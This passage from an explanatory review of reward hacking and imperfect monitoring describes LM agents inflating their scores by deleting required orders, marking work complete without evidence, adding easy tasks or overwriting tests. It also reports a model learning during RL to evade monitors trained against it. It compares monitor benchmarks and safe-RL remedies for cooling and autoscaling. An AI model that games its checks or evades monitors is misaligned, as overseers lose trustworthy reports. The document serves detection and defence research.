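Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching every fault, which would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. One simple way to cut false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors at each step were independent, the detector would wrongly flag only 0.04% of healthy pairs of steps and still catch 90% of faulty ones, and about 69% of alarms would be real. In practice the errors are seldom independent, so the gain is smaller. For example, an open window that makes one temperature reading look wrong will do the same to the next.

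### Telling reward hacking from honest failure

A second model can read the transcript of a language-model agent's actions and flag suspicious behaviour. Most of the false alarms that matter come from unintentional errors, because these can also give an agent a higher score than its work deserves.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test around this distinction. An agent has to check four fictional orders against delivery records and submit a report. The agent's visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The tools are designed to let the agent cheat in two ways, by removing required orders from the list or by marking orders complete without the evidence.

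The labels come from replaying each episode and undoing the suspected cheating. In one example with six orders, an agent finishes three correctly, removes the other three and scores 100%. Putting the three orders back lowers the score to 50%, which shows that removing them inflated it. Another agent attempts all six, gets three wrong and also scores 100%. It removed no orders, so there is nothing to undo and the episode is labelled an honest failure. The labels record behaviour and can't show whether the agent cheated on purpose or was confused.

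A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 episodes, which included 14 attempts to cheat, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Kezendirane then gave the same transcripts to several monitors, with either a narrow prompt that named the two kinds of cheating or a broad one that covered any action that raised the score without real progress. The AUROC measures how well the monitors distinguished attempts to cheat from the 29 honest failures that had inflated scores.

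| Monitor | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, narrow prompt | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, broad prompt | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, narrow prompt | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad prompt | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two hand-written rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Depending on the prompt, the small monitor either flagged most honest failures or missed most of the cheating. Gemini was better at telling honest failures from cheating and met a standard Kezendirane had set in advance, but with only 14 attempts the uncertainty is large (0.66 to 0.93 for the broad prompt). The small monitor also seems to react to something other than inflated scores. In a later set of honest episodes, it flagged 48% of the failures and 35% of the successes, even though nearly all of those failures scored below the agent's real progress.

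The hand-written rules did best because they look for the two kinds of cheating that the designer knew about. A further test used a kind that neither the rules nor the prompts mention, in which the agent adds extra orders and completes them. If it has finished two of its four required orders, adding and completing two easy ones raises its score from 50% to 67%. The rules and Gemini both caught none of 25 such episodes, although most of Gemini's explanations mentioned the extra orders. Llama 8B, given the narrow prompt and the full log of actions, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest episodes that looked similar. But every one of its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing required orders. An engineer who checked those explanations against the log would probably have dismissed the alarms.

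Other benchmarks differ widely on how well monitors work. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 made only one false accusation on clear-cut programming problems and, as far as they know, missed nothing. They think detection is probably harder with larger programs and more complex objectives. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 artificial transcripts, 249 of them honest. The best model had an F1 score of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Comparison worked better when more of the transcripts in the group were honest.

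Cheating is even harder to detect in long transcripts. HackBench, also by Li and colleagues, has 169 transcripts from agents doing AI research, with a median of 264 commands. Monitors have to identify the commands in which the agent cheats, and the median transcript has one. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of about 65%. Most of the cheating was inserted artificially. Every transcript contains some cheating, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

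Some cheating may not be visible in the transcript. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model only the task, the transcript and the reported result. The model correctly judged whether a run was honest 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. By majority vote over three tries, it missed 65% of the cheating and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. A transcript shows what an agent tried to do, but checking whether the attempt affected the score may require other records. According to Kezendirane, BenchShield's own detector reaches 96% accuracy by using evidence from the surrounding infrastructure.

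A monitor's precision also depends on how common cheating is. In the 60 episodes, nine of the ten that Gemini flagged with the broad prompt were real attempts to cheat. If only 1% of transcripts contained cheating and the rest were honest failures, about 19% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Real rates vary widely. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found average hacking rates from 21% to 76%, depending on the agent, while Li and colleagues rarely saw cheating when the instructions forbade it. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on a company's own logs until someone has estimated how common cheating is there.

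### Monitoring that fails with the system

All of these detectors need to be running when the fault occurs. At Slack, the dashboards depended on the same overloaded network as the service. Google had a similar problem in its June 2025 cloud outage. It posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes such notices, according to its incident report, as reproduced by the booking company Ventrata.

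The dependence can be hard to see from outside. Grafana Cloud (2025), which sells monitoring to other companies, warned during the same outage that all its products, including alerting, might be affected in every deployment, including those on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. So a company could have kept its service and its monitoring with different suppliers and still been exposed to Google's outage.

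Suppose a detector catches 95% of faults on ordinary days, but half of all serious outages also disable it. It will then catch fewer than 48% of serious outages. This gap is easy to overlook because a monitor that sends messages only when it finds a fault is silent both when all is well and when it has stopped working. A common remedy is to have the monitor send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a separate system that raises an alarm when the signal stops. Engineers can also run probers, programs that send test requests and check the answers. Probers and automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers when the company lost one of its data-centre zones in October 2026, according to Google Cloud (2026). A prober outside a failed zone can report that the zone has stopped answering, even when equipment inside may be unable to.

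### When a detector becomes part of the reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a detector raises an alarm makes the absence of an alarm another proxy for good behaviour. The agent can avoid the penalty by behaving properly or by misbehaving in a way that the detector doesn't recognise, and training favours whichever yields more reward.

Suppose a detector recognises 19 of 20 equally common ways to cheat, so it catches 95% of cheating before training. If training with a penalty for detected cheating pushes the agent towards the twentieth way, the same detector may end up catching almost nothing. Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that a detector used in training would have to withstand an agent optimising against it.

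In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a small language model that could cheat on programming problems by overwriting the tests. The model learned to evade monitors that had been highly accurate before training, and a monitor's initial accuracy poorly predicted how well it would keep detecting cheating. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes performed as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn.

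One precaution is to keep a second detector out of training and use it only for evaluation. It needs to work differently from the first. When Wong and colleagues trained against one language-model judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

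## Redesigning the reward

Adding a detector's alarms to the reward gives the agent another proxy to exploit. A designer can instead change how the reward treats the quantities it already includes, or limit how strongly training optimizes the reward. These changes address badly defined rewards and conditions the designer didn't foresee, but they can't correct a wrong sensor reading.

### Removing credit for inaction

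If a reward pays for saving something, an agent can score well by doing nothing. Ali and colleagues had to deal with this in their hotel controller, which chooses a valve opening between 0% and 100% every five minutes. Its reward is

R = w_c × comfort + w_e × energy − c_s × valve movement − w_v × valve opening

The comfort term is 0 while the temperature is within 0.5°C of its target, and falls in steps to −1 when the temperature is 2°C away. The energy term is −α(E − T) when consumption E is at or above a low target T, and +β(T − E) when it is below. The developers set w_c to 0.4, w_e to 0.6, and α to 1.5 or 2.5 depending on the type of unit. They set β to zero because a bonus for using less energy would reward the agent when a valve was closed, even if comfort fell sharply.

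Suppose, on an invented scale, that T is 0.2 and keeping a room comfortable uses 0.5 units of energy. With α at 1.5, and ignoring the valve penalties, the reward for cooling the room is 0.6 × (−1.5 × 0.3) = −0.27. A closed valve uses no energy but incurs a comfort penalty of 0.4. If β were also 1.5, the closed valve would earn a bonus of 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.18, bringing its reward to −0.22, which is higher than the reward for cooling. With β at zero, its reward is −0.40, which is lower.

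Even with this change, closing the valve can earn a higher reward than cooling the room. On a hotter day, cooling might use 0.7 and earn −0.45, and a closed valve would earn −0.40. This happens because the comfort penalty stops growing at 2°C from the target, while the energy penalty keeps rising. The cap on comfort also makes learning harder, because an agent whose room is 4°C too warm gains nothing by cooling it by 1°C. In one simulated training run, the room was more than 2°C from the target in between 11% and 51% of steps.

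The formula also depends on the energy meter. The hotel's energy reading is missing until someone repairs the meter. If a program recorded the missing reading as zero, the energy term would take its best possible value, and a positive β would add a bonus for the broken meter.

In the developers' simulator, comfort violations on one unit fell from 57.4% to 42.3% and energy use fell by about 10%. This is weak evidence, given the simulator's known errors, and the agent has not yet controlled a real valve. Setting β to zero, like Google's decision to count errors as active requests, closes one loophole that the designers had noticed.

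### Limits in place of fixed weights

With fixed weights, an agent can trade away something the designer considers essential, and the TU Wien tests showed how much a result can depend on the weights. A designer can avoid this by setting a limit on the harm and letting training find the weight. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, state the usual form of the problem:

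maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ

J_r is the policy's expected return, J_c is its expected cost and κ is the limit. For the online shop, the cost could be the share of intervals that miss the SLO. A common way to solve the problem is to combine the two quantities in a Lagrangian, which charges the policy for exceeding the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − κ)

The multiplier λ is the price of a violation. Training improves the policy at the current price and then updates the price, with a step size η:

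new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_c(π) − κ))

On the busy day described earlier, the shop needs 60 servers to meet its target, and each server subtracts 0.02 points from the reward. With a fixed reward of 1 point for meeting the target, running one server scored higher than running all 60. In this example, the owner allows the shop to miss the target in 1% of intervals. λ starts at 1 and η is 0.1. After each interval, the program updates λ and the policy picks the better of the two options. The table leaves out λκ, which is the same for both options.

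| Updates so far | λ | Score with one server | Score with 60 servers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −1.020 | −1.200 | One |
| 1 | 1.099 | −1.119 | −1.200 | One |
| 2 | 1.198 | −1.218 | −1.200 | 60 |
| 21 | 1.179 | −1.199 | −1.200 | One |
| 22 | 1.278 | −1.298 | −1.200 | 60 |

Each miss raises λ by 0.099, and each success lowers it by 0.001. After the 22nd update, the policy runs 60 servers for 99 intervals, drops to one server for one interval, and repeats. The shop therefore misses its target in exactly 1% of intervals, as the owner allowed, but in those intervals it fails nearly every customer. A limit on the average miss rate permits this. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a method for limits that apply in each state.

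The multiplier can also overshoot. If the database stalls for 100 intervals and the shop misses its target whatever the policy does, λ rises by 9.9. It then takes 9,900 good intervals, or about 41 hours at 15 seconds each, to come back down. Right after the stall, the policy would pay for more than 500 servers to avoid a single miss. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains that the standard update acts like integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. It adds a term for the current violation and another for its rate of change, which damps the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating disturbances and compensating for them, though it was tested only in simulation.

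The multiplier update is therefore a controller too, and a faulty measurement can mislead it. If the shop's crashed timer records every interval as meeting the target, λ keeps falling. Within 99 intervals the policy switches to one server, and λ never rises again because no violations are recorded. Biased cost estimates can also mislead the update, even when the instruments work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) found that bias in a neural network's cost estimates was enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, so its method had to set the multiplier from the actual cost of each training episode.

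Errors in what the agent observes matter more under a constraint, because the best policy usually leaves no margin. Liu, Guo and colleagues prove that if breaking the limit, κ, would bring a higher return, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly κ. A small error in its observations can push that cost over the limit. They also show that any policy with a higher return than the best permitted one must break the limit. An operator who watches only the reward could therefore mistake a violation for an improvement. A stricter limit would leave some room for error but would lower the return.

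A constraint also covers only what the designer thought to limit. *Correlated Proxies* objects that constraints just move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. An SLO that counts fast error pages as successes is still wrong as a limit. But a limit of 1% is probably easier for an owner to choose and defend than a weight of 1.18.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

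Designers usually write a reward with certain situations in mind, and it may give arbitrary scores in other situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that maximises the reward as written may drive straight into it.

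The inference starts from an assumption about designers, which is that they tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the true reward and v is the written one, the probability that a designer who wants w writes v is

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that v produces in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. It has nothing to do with the β in the hotel formula. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

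P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) × P(w)

Suppose Alice could write only two rewards, one that penalises driving on grass and one that ignores it. If driving on grass is harmful, the first reward leads to behaviour worth 3 points to her, and the second to behaviour worth 1. If it is harmless, the first leads to behaviour worth 2, because of the detours, and the second to behaviour worth 3. With β at 1, she would penalise grass with probability 0.88 if driving on it were harmful and 0.27 if it were harmless. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, her choice to penalise grass raises the probability that driving on it is harmful from 50% to 77%.

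Her reward provides no such evidence about lava because the training environment contained no lava. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it predict the same behaviour there. If the robot started with a 50% probability that crossing lava costs 10 points, that probability is still 50% after it sees her reward.

The robot also needs a cautious way to use this uncertainty. Suppose crossing the lava saves 6 points of travel but carries an average penalty of 5 points across the plausible rewards. A robot that maximises expected reward still crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of these rewards. Under that reward, crossing gives a net loss of 4 points, so the robot goes round.

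The same method can handle two signals that agreed in training but later disagree. In another test, two sensors both identified the terrain correctly during training, but afterwards one classified some cells as grass and the other classified them as the target. Rewards based on either sensor fitted the training equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In the shop, fast responses and completed sales would normally rise and fall together. If they stopped doing so, the same reasoning would favour policies that do well on both, provided the designer had included sales among the quantities that might matter.

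In simulated grids, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. Every method did much worse when a program first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target and passed on only the label. The program had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the robot couldn't recover the discarded information.

The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would keep away from an unexpected pot of gold as well as from lava, and they suggest having it ask the designer. Their version also assumes a fairly simple form of reward and has to solve many planning problems, which limits it to small environments.

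The method also doesn't fit the boat race well. It assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in training, which was false here because the lagoon was already there. An agent that relied on this assumption would treat circling in the lagoon as evidence that the designers wanted circling. The method suits a reward that worked where the designer tested it and is now used in a new situation, such as the first time a database stalls.

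### Discounting uncertain rewards

An agent can also learn to be cautious where its estimates of the reward are unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

score = μ ÷ (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

The agent keeps five separate estimates of an action's long-term reward, with average μ and standard deviation σ_m. The ratings from three annotators have standard deviation σ_h. The experiments set λ to 2 and both α and β to 0.5.

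Suppose the estimates for one action average 8, with σ_m at 0.5 and σ_h at 1. Its score is 8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2. Another action's estimates average 6, with both deviations at 0.2, so its score is 6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 4.3. The agent picks the second action, though the first has the higher average estimate.

The formula works as intended only when the estimates are positive, but the router's rewards were all negative. Dividing a negative number by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so the agent would prefer the server it knows less about. For example, if the estimate for server A were −100 with no disagreement, A would score −100. If the estimate for server B were −120 with enough disagreement to make the divisor 2, B would score −60, and the agent would choose it.

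Singha tested the method in grids where a goal was worth 10 points and one or more traps appeared to be worth 4 but did harm by the true reward. In the largest grid, ordinary learning made about 4,290 trap visits in the last 100 episodes and the new method made 274, a reduction of 93.6%. (Another table gives 141 and 10 for the same grid and period, which is a similar reduction from very different counts.) Tests on the smallest grid separated the parts of the method:

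| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of uncertainty but does not discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts by annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts by the estimates' disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts by both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty made little difference until the agent acted on it. But the agent also had to reach the goal as well as avoid traps, and it may not have done so. In the largest grid, its average reward was 1.23. An agent that reached the goal in every episode would have earned at least 2, even if it used all 80 steps with a penalty of 0.1 each. In the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent gets for using all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap. Singha reports that the agent learned to reach the goal there, which is consistent with its observed return of 9.1 but not with its true return. The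 gap between those two returns is 13.1 by the paper's definition, but the paper reports 3.2.

The simulated annotators also made the traps easy to find. One annotator's random errors had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so disagreement between annotators marked the traps. Real annotators might all find a trap attractive, in which case disagreement would not reveal it.

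The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where the uncertainty is greatest. This is reasonable for rare situations, where an agent has little data. It fails for the shop's crashed timer, which gives the same wrong figure to all five estimates. With more data, the estimates agree more closely, so the discount shrinks even though the reward is still wrong.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

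Because proxies tend to fail on unfamiliar behaviour, *Correlated Proxies* penalises an agent for departing from a baseline policy that people already consider acceptable. Training maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ²

where χ² measures how differently the two policies behave. If p and q are the shares of time that the new policy and the baseline spend on a given combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less, then

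χ² = sum of p² ÷ q, minus 1

The paper sets the penalty weight λ to √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward, where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline policy. A proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward therefore needs a weaker penalty. The paper proves that the true reward improves whenever the gain in proxy reward is larger than the penalty, but this holds only if the new policy never does anything that the baseline never does.

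Suppose cars stop on the ramp 1% of the time under the baseline, and the new policy differs only in how often they stop. Let r be 0.6, so √(1 − r²) is 0.8. If cars now stop 2% of the time, χ² is about 0.01 and the penalty is 0.08 standard deviations of the proxy reward. If they stop half the time, χ² is about 24 and the penalty is 3.9 standard deviations. The agent can therefore adjust its driving slightly with almost no penalty, but blocking the ramp is worthwhile only if it produces a very large gain in average speed.

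### Why visited states matter

A simpler penalty, commonly used by developers of language models, compares how likely the two policies are to choose each action. It can miss small differences that add up. Suppose 100 requests arrive in every interval, and the baseline handles all of them while a new policy handles 99. The two policies behave almost identically in any one interval, but after 1,000 intervals the new policy has 1,000 requests waiting.

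*Correlated Proxies* shows the same effect in the insulin simulator, where the proxy rewards saving money. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the baseline's action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states measures that drift directly. The paper also proves that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because no later states follow from it.

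The paper compared the penalties in three of the simulators from Pan and colleagues' work. Each number is the median true reward over five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

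Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone, but only the second improved on the baseline in all three simulators. In the traffic simulator, it achieved 84% of the gain from training on the true reward, compared with 86% in the insulin simulator and only 11% in the epidemic simulator. The epidemic proxy omits political cost entirely, and a penalty can't add a goal that the proxy leaves out.

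These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. Their method trains the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy, and chooses r by the resulting worst-case score. It had better worst-case results than the original method, and its true rewards were competitive. But the designer still has to assume a value for r, and Liu, Sun and Zheng know of no principled way to find the best one.

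They also examined states that the baseline never visits, where the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong. In theory the penalty keeps the agent out of these states, but it relies on a neural network to estimate how unusual each state is. They found that the original training left this network inaccurate, and some agents still entered these states. Training the network for longer made this much rarer.

A fault can also put the system in an unfamiliar state, whatever the agent does. If the shop's old rule never ran during a database stall, its records contain no examples of how to handle one. If it did run during stalls, it removed servers, and the penalty would train the new agent to do the same.

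The hotel controller's second version uses a related penalty. Each night's training penalizes the new policy by the squared difference between its valve setting and the one the current policy would choose. In a replay of 60 days of data, a version without this and some related changes drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller. The penalty compares actions, so it could in principle miss slow drift of the kind seen in the insulin simulator.

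### What the designer still has to trust

The main objection to these remedies is that each assumes part of what the designer lacks. A constraint needs a correct measurement of violations, and inverse reward design needs an environment where the written reward worked. Discounting needs estimates that disagree where they are wrong, and the penalty on departures needs an acceptable baseline. The early-stopping rule needs a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward disagree. Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem suggests that some such assumption is unavoidable.

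One reply is that the trusted part can be quite poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a flawed proxy and a reference policy. It trains an agent on the proxy, then repeatedly asks a person which is better, a run from the agent or one from the reference policy. When the person disagrees with the proxy, the method mainly lowers the reward for the run the person judged worse, then trains the agent again. It tries to leave the reward unchanged where the person and the proxy agree. For the shop, someone would compare a day of completed sales with a day of fast error pages, and the method would lower the reward for the errors.

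The method matched or beat every alternative in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators, even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. This weakens the objection as it applies to the baseline, because a bad policy can still provide a useful comparison. But the method now relies on the person's judgements, which the researchers simulated from the true reward with some random error. In another of their tasks, a robot has to water tomatoes, but all the tomatoes look watered to it when it stands in a sprinkler. The simulated judge knew which tomatoes were wet, whereas a person who saw only what the robot saw would wrongly prefer the run in which it stood in the sprinkler.

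Another approach is to combine two imperfect training signals so that each can make up for the other's errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a proxy reward and occasional corrections from a person, who viewed part of a run and could suggest a better action for one of its steps. In Atari games and simulated highway driving, agents that used both signals could do better than agents that used only one.

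Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that the two sources are probably wrong in different situations. A majority vote worked for corrupted rewards under the same condition, and a shared fault violates it here too. For example, an engineer who corrects the autoscaler using the crashed timer's figures will approve of the same small number of servers that the reward favours.

Both remedies reduce how much a designer has to trust, which helps when good data are expensive, but the designer still has to trust something. It therefore makes sense to choose the remedy that depends on whatever is most reliable in the system. If the shop's owner trusts the payment company's records more than the timer, a limit on lost sales is better than a limit on slow responses. The owner would then need some other measure to check the trained policy.

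## Acting safely when readings cannot be trusted

A controller has to keep acting from the time a sensor fails until someone repairs it. An autoscaler, for example, recalculates the number of servers every 15 seconds, and even a decision to leave that number unchanged can turn out badly. If the controller is still learning, its designer also has to keep the bad readings out of training.

### Filling in for silent servers

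A missing reading is the easiest fault to handle, because nobody has to work out whether the reading is wrong. When some servers don't report their load, the Kubernetes autoscaler fills in values that make any change smaller. It first averages the load of the servers that do report. If that average is low enough to remove servers, the autoscaler recalculates as if every server with no reading were running at 100% of the target load. If the average is high enough to add servers, it counts those with no reading as 0%.

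Suppose the shop has ten servers and a target of 60%, and two servers stop reporting. On a quiet evening the other eight average 30%, and using only their readings would give 10 × 30 ÷ 60 = 5 servers. Counting the missing two at 60% raises the average to 36% and gives 6. During a sale the eight average 90%, and using only their readings would give 15. Counting the missing two at zero lowers the average to 72% and gives 12.

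The table compares this rule with simpler ones. The last column shows a moderate surge in which five of the ten servers are silent and the others average 70%. For "Hold the last value", we assume that each silent server last reported 50%.

| Treatment of silent servers | Quiet evening | Sale | Surge, half silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Fill with zero | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Hold the last value | 6 | 14 | 10 |
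| Kubernetes rule | 6 | 12 | 10 |

Replacing missing readings with zero always pushes towards fewer servers, and in the surge it removes four from a busy service. Kubernetes also fills in zeros in the surge, but it takes no action if the resulting average reverses the direction of the change or is within 10% of the target. Holding the last value works well for short gaps. Over a long gap it turns a missing reading into a stuck one, so a server that stopped reporting during the sale would still count as 90% loaded at midnight.

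An operator can also give the autoscaler several measurements. It calculates a number of servers from each and uses the largest. If it can't fetch one of the measurements, it may still add servers but won't remove any. In the earlier example of 100 servers and a stalled database, an autoscaler that also read thread use would have kept its servers, even if the thread readings had disappeared. With those readings available and a target of 60%, it would have tried to scale to 167 servers, which would not have helped the database.

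None of this helps with a reading that is present but wrong. When five load readings stick at 30%, every server is still reporting, so the rule never applies.

The caution can also waste capacity. In a comment on Red Hat Bugzilla (2019), a public bug tracker, an engineer explained that an autoscaler failed to remove surplus capacity because its measurements often omitted one copy of a program. The autoscaler assumed the missing copy was using all the processor time it had requested, which is more cautious than assuming the target load. According to its log, the autoscaler proposed running one copy and, 15 seconds later, two. The current rule follows the highest recommendation from the last five minutes, so an occasional proposal of two would keep both copies running.

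### Slow to remove, quick to add

The five-minute wait protects against short faults of any kind, including undetected ones. The autoscaler makes about 20 calculations in five minutes and acts on the highest, so one normal reading is enough to keep it from removing servers, even if the other 19 are too low. A fault that makes load look low for four minutes therefore removes no servers.

In a longer stall, the service with 100 servers drops to 50 after about five minutes and to 25 after about ten. An operator can also cap removals at, say, 10% of the servers per minute, which would leave 51 running at that point. Neither setting stops the decline, but both give an engineer more time to notice it.

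The price is low. If half the visitors really have left, keeping 50 surplus servers for five minutes costs about four server-hours.

Kubernetes does not apply this wait when adding servers. By default it can double the number of servers every 15 seconds, from 100 to 1,600 within a minute if the operator's maximum allows it. This makes sense when a surge is real and new servers are easy to start. But a burst of new servers can also do damage, as it did in Slack's outage, so an operator who relies on one service to set up every server may want to limit additions too.

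### Filtering what a hotel's models learn from

The hotel system that Ali and colleagues describe has to protect its training as well as its actions. Besides the agent that chooses valve positions, it includes a forecaster, which predicts each cooling unit's temperature five minutes ahead. The forecaster updates its weights after every reading, so each bad reading is also a bad training example. Five gates stand between a reading and those weights:

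| Gate | What it does |
|---|---|
| Missing reading | Fills a missing input from the unit's own recent values at that time of day, and a missing target with the forecast |
| Range | Limits temperatures to a physically possible range and other readings to a band around their average |
| Number | Replaces values such as infinity with zero |
| Learning | Blocks updates with an infinite or undefined error, and caps the size of the rest |
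| Lifecycle | Rejects faulty cycles, saves the weights safely and refuses to start if they don't fit the model |

The value used to fill in a missing reading can strongly affect what the forecaster learns. Suppose the forecast is 22°C and the reading never arrives. Filling in the forecast makes the error zero, so the forecaster learns nothing from the gap. Filling in 0°C would make the error 22°C. Because the forecaster trains on squared errors, this one gap would count about 3,000 times as much as an ordinary error of 0.4°C, unless another gate caught it.

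The cap limits how far any single reading can move the weights. When Ali and colleagues replayed the hotel's records, three one-reading spikes of 3.3°C to 5.1°C left no lasting error, and the forecasts settled within 45 minutes. But a long run of bad readings can still mislead the forecaster. A sensor stuck at 22°C supplies 288 plausible readings a day, all of which would pass the gates, and the forecaster would gradually learn to predict 22°C.

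The gates protect only the forecaster. The valve agent does not yet use the forecasts, and its nightly training has a separate safeguard. It treats a gap in the data as an interruption, never as the end of an episode. With a discount rate of 0.98, an agent that earns −0.3 at every step has a long-run return of −0.3 ÷ 0.02 = −15. If the learner treated a gap as an ending, the last state before it would appear to be worth −0.3 instead of −15, and the agent would learn to favour whatever tends to precede a gap.

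The learner also uses totals of recorded rewards, but only from points followed by at least 194 steps (about 16 hours) without a gap. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of the unseen rewards to about 2%.

### Limits that no training can change

A fixed program checks every command before it can reach a valve. It lets the position move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, counted from the last command carried out, whichever controller issued it. A second check holds each position for three cycles and ignores changes of less than 2 points. Neither check has trainable parameters. If the agent suddenly tried to close a valve that was 60% open, the valve would take at least half an hour to close. The limit slows a bad decision but does not reverse it, so a sensor that stays wrong can still lead the agent to open or close the valve fully.

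Another fixed rule determines whether the agent may act at all. Each unit starts in shadow mode. It can become active after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or if an operator approves it. If the measured rate reaches 60%, the system returns the unit to shadow mode. This standard is loose, since a unit could break its limits half the time and stay active. If the system measures violations with the room's own temperature sensor, as seems likely, a sensor stuck at the target would show none, however hot the room became.

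Neither version of the agent has yet controlled a building, so the shadow trial on 104 units shows what the agent advises but not the effects of that advice. The agent generally advises wider valve openings in warmer rooms, but on small fan-driven units its advice jumps between extremes. The fans on those units were off in 23% of cycles, a condition missing from the training data.

The hotel's broken energy meter also left savings unmeasured, because the system records missing energy readings as blank and then leaves the savings blank too. A working meter would not have been enough, because a controller in shadow mode saves no energy. Ali and colleagues estimate that measuring a 10% saving to within 5 percentage points, with only 68% confidence, would take about four weeks of active control.

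### DeepMind's cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier trials in real buildings by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane. A learned agent ran the chillers, which make cold water for air conditioning, at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the agent and Trane's hand-written controller ran on alternate days for three months. After adjustment for weather and cooling demand, the agent used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept readings within their limits about as often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 13% to the mixed-use building, and describes the trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

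The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future readings. It could guarantee the first kind by never proposing a forbidden action. The second kind, such as keeping the supply water at or below 45°F, required a prediction. Every five minutes the agent considered up to 100,000 possible actions. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained readings for each one. The agent kept an action only if

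average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Suppose two actions both have an average predicted water temperature of 44.5°F, but the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3°F for the first and 0.8°F for the second. The agent adds the standard deviation to the average, so it keeps the first action (44.8°F) and rejects the second (45.3°F). From the remaining actions, it usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks.

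Control went back to the hand-written controller if no action remained or if the agent broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. The operators could also switch the agent off manually. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar design, which discards uncertain actions and falls back to a default strategy when none is safe. In a simulated office, it had about 12% fewer comfort violations than comparable learned controllers, with similar energy use.

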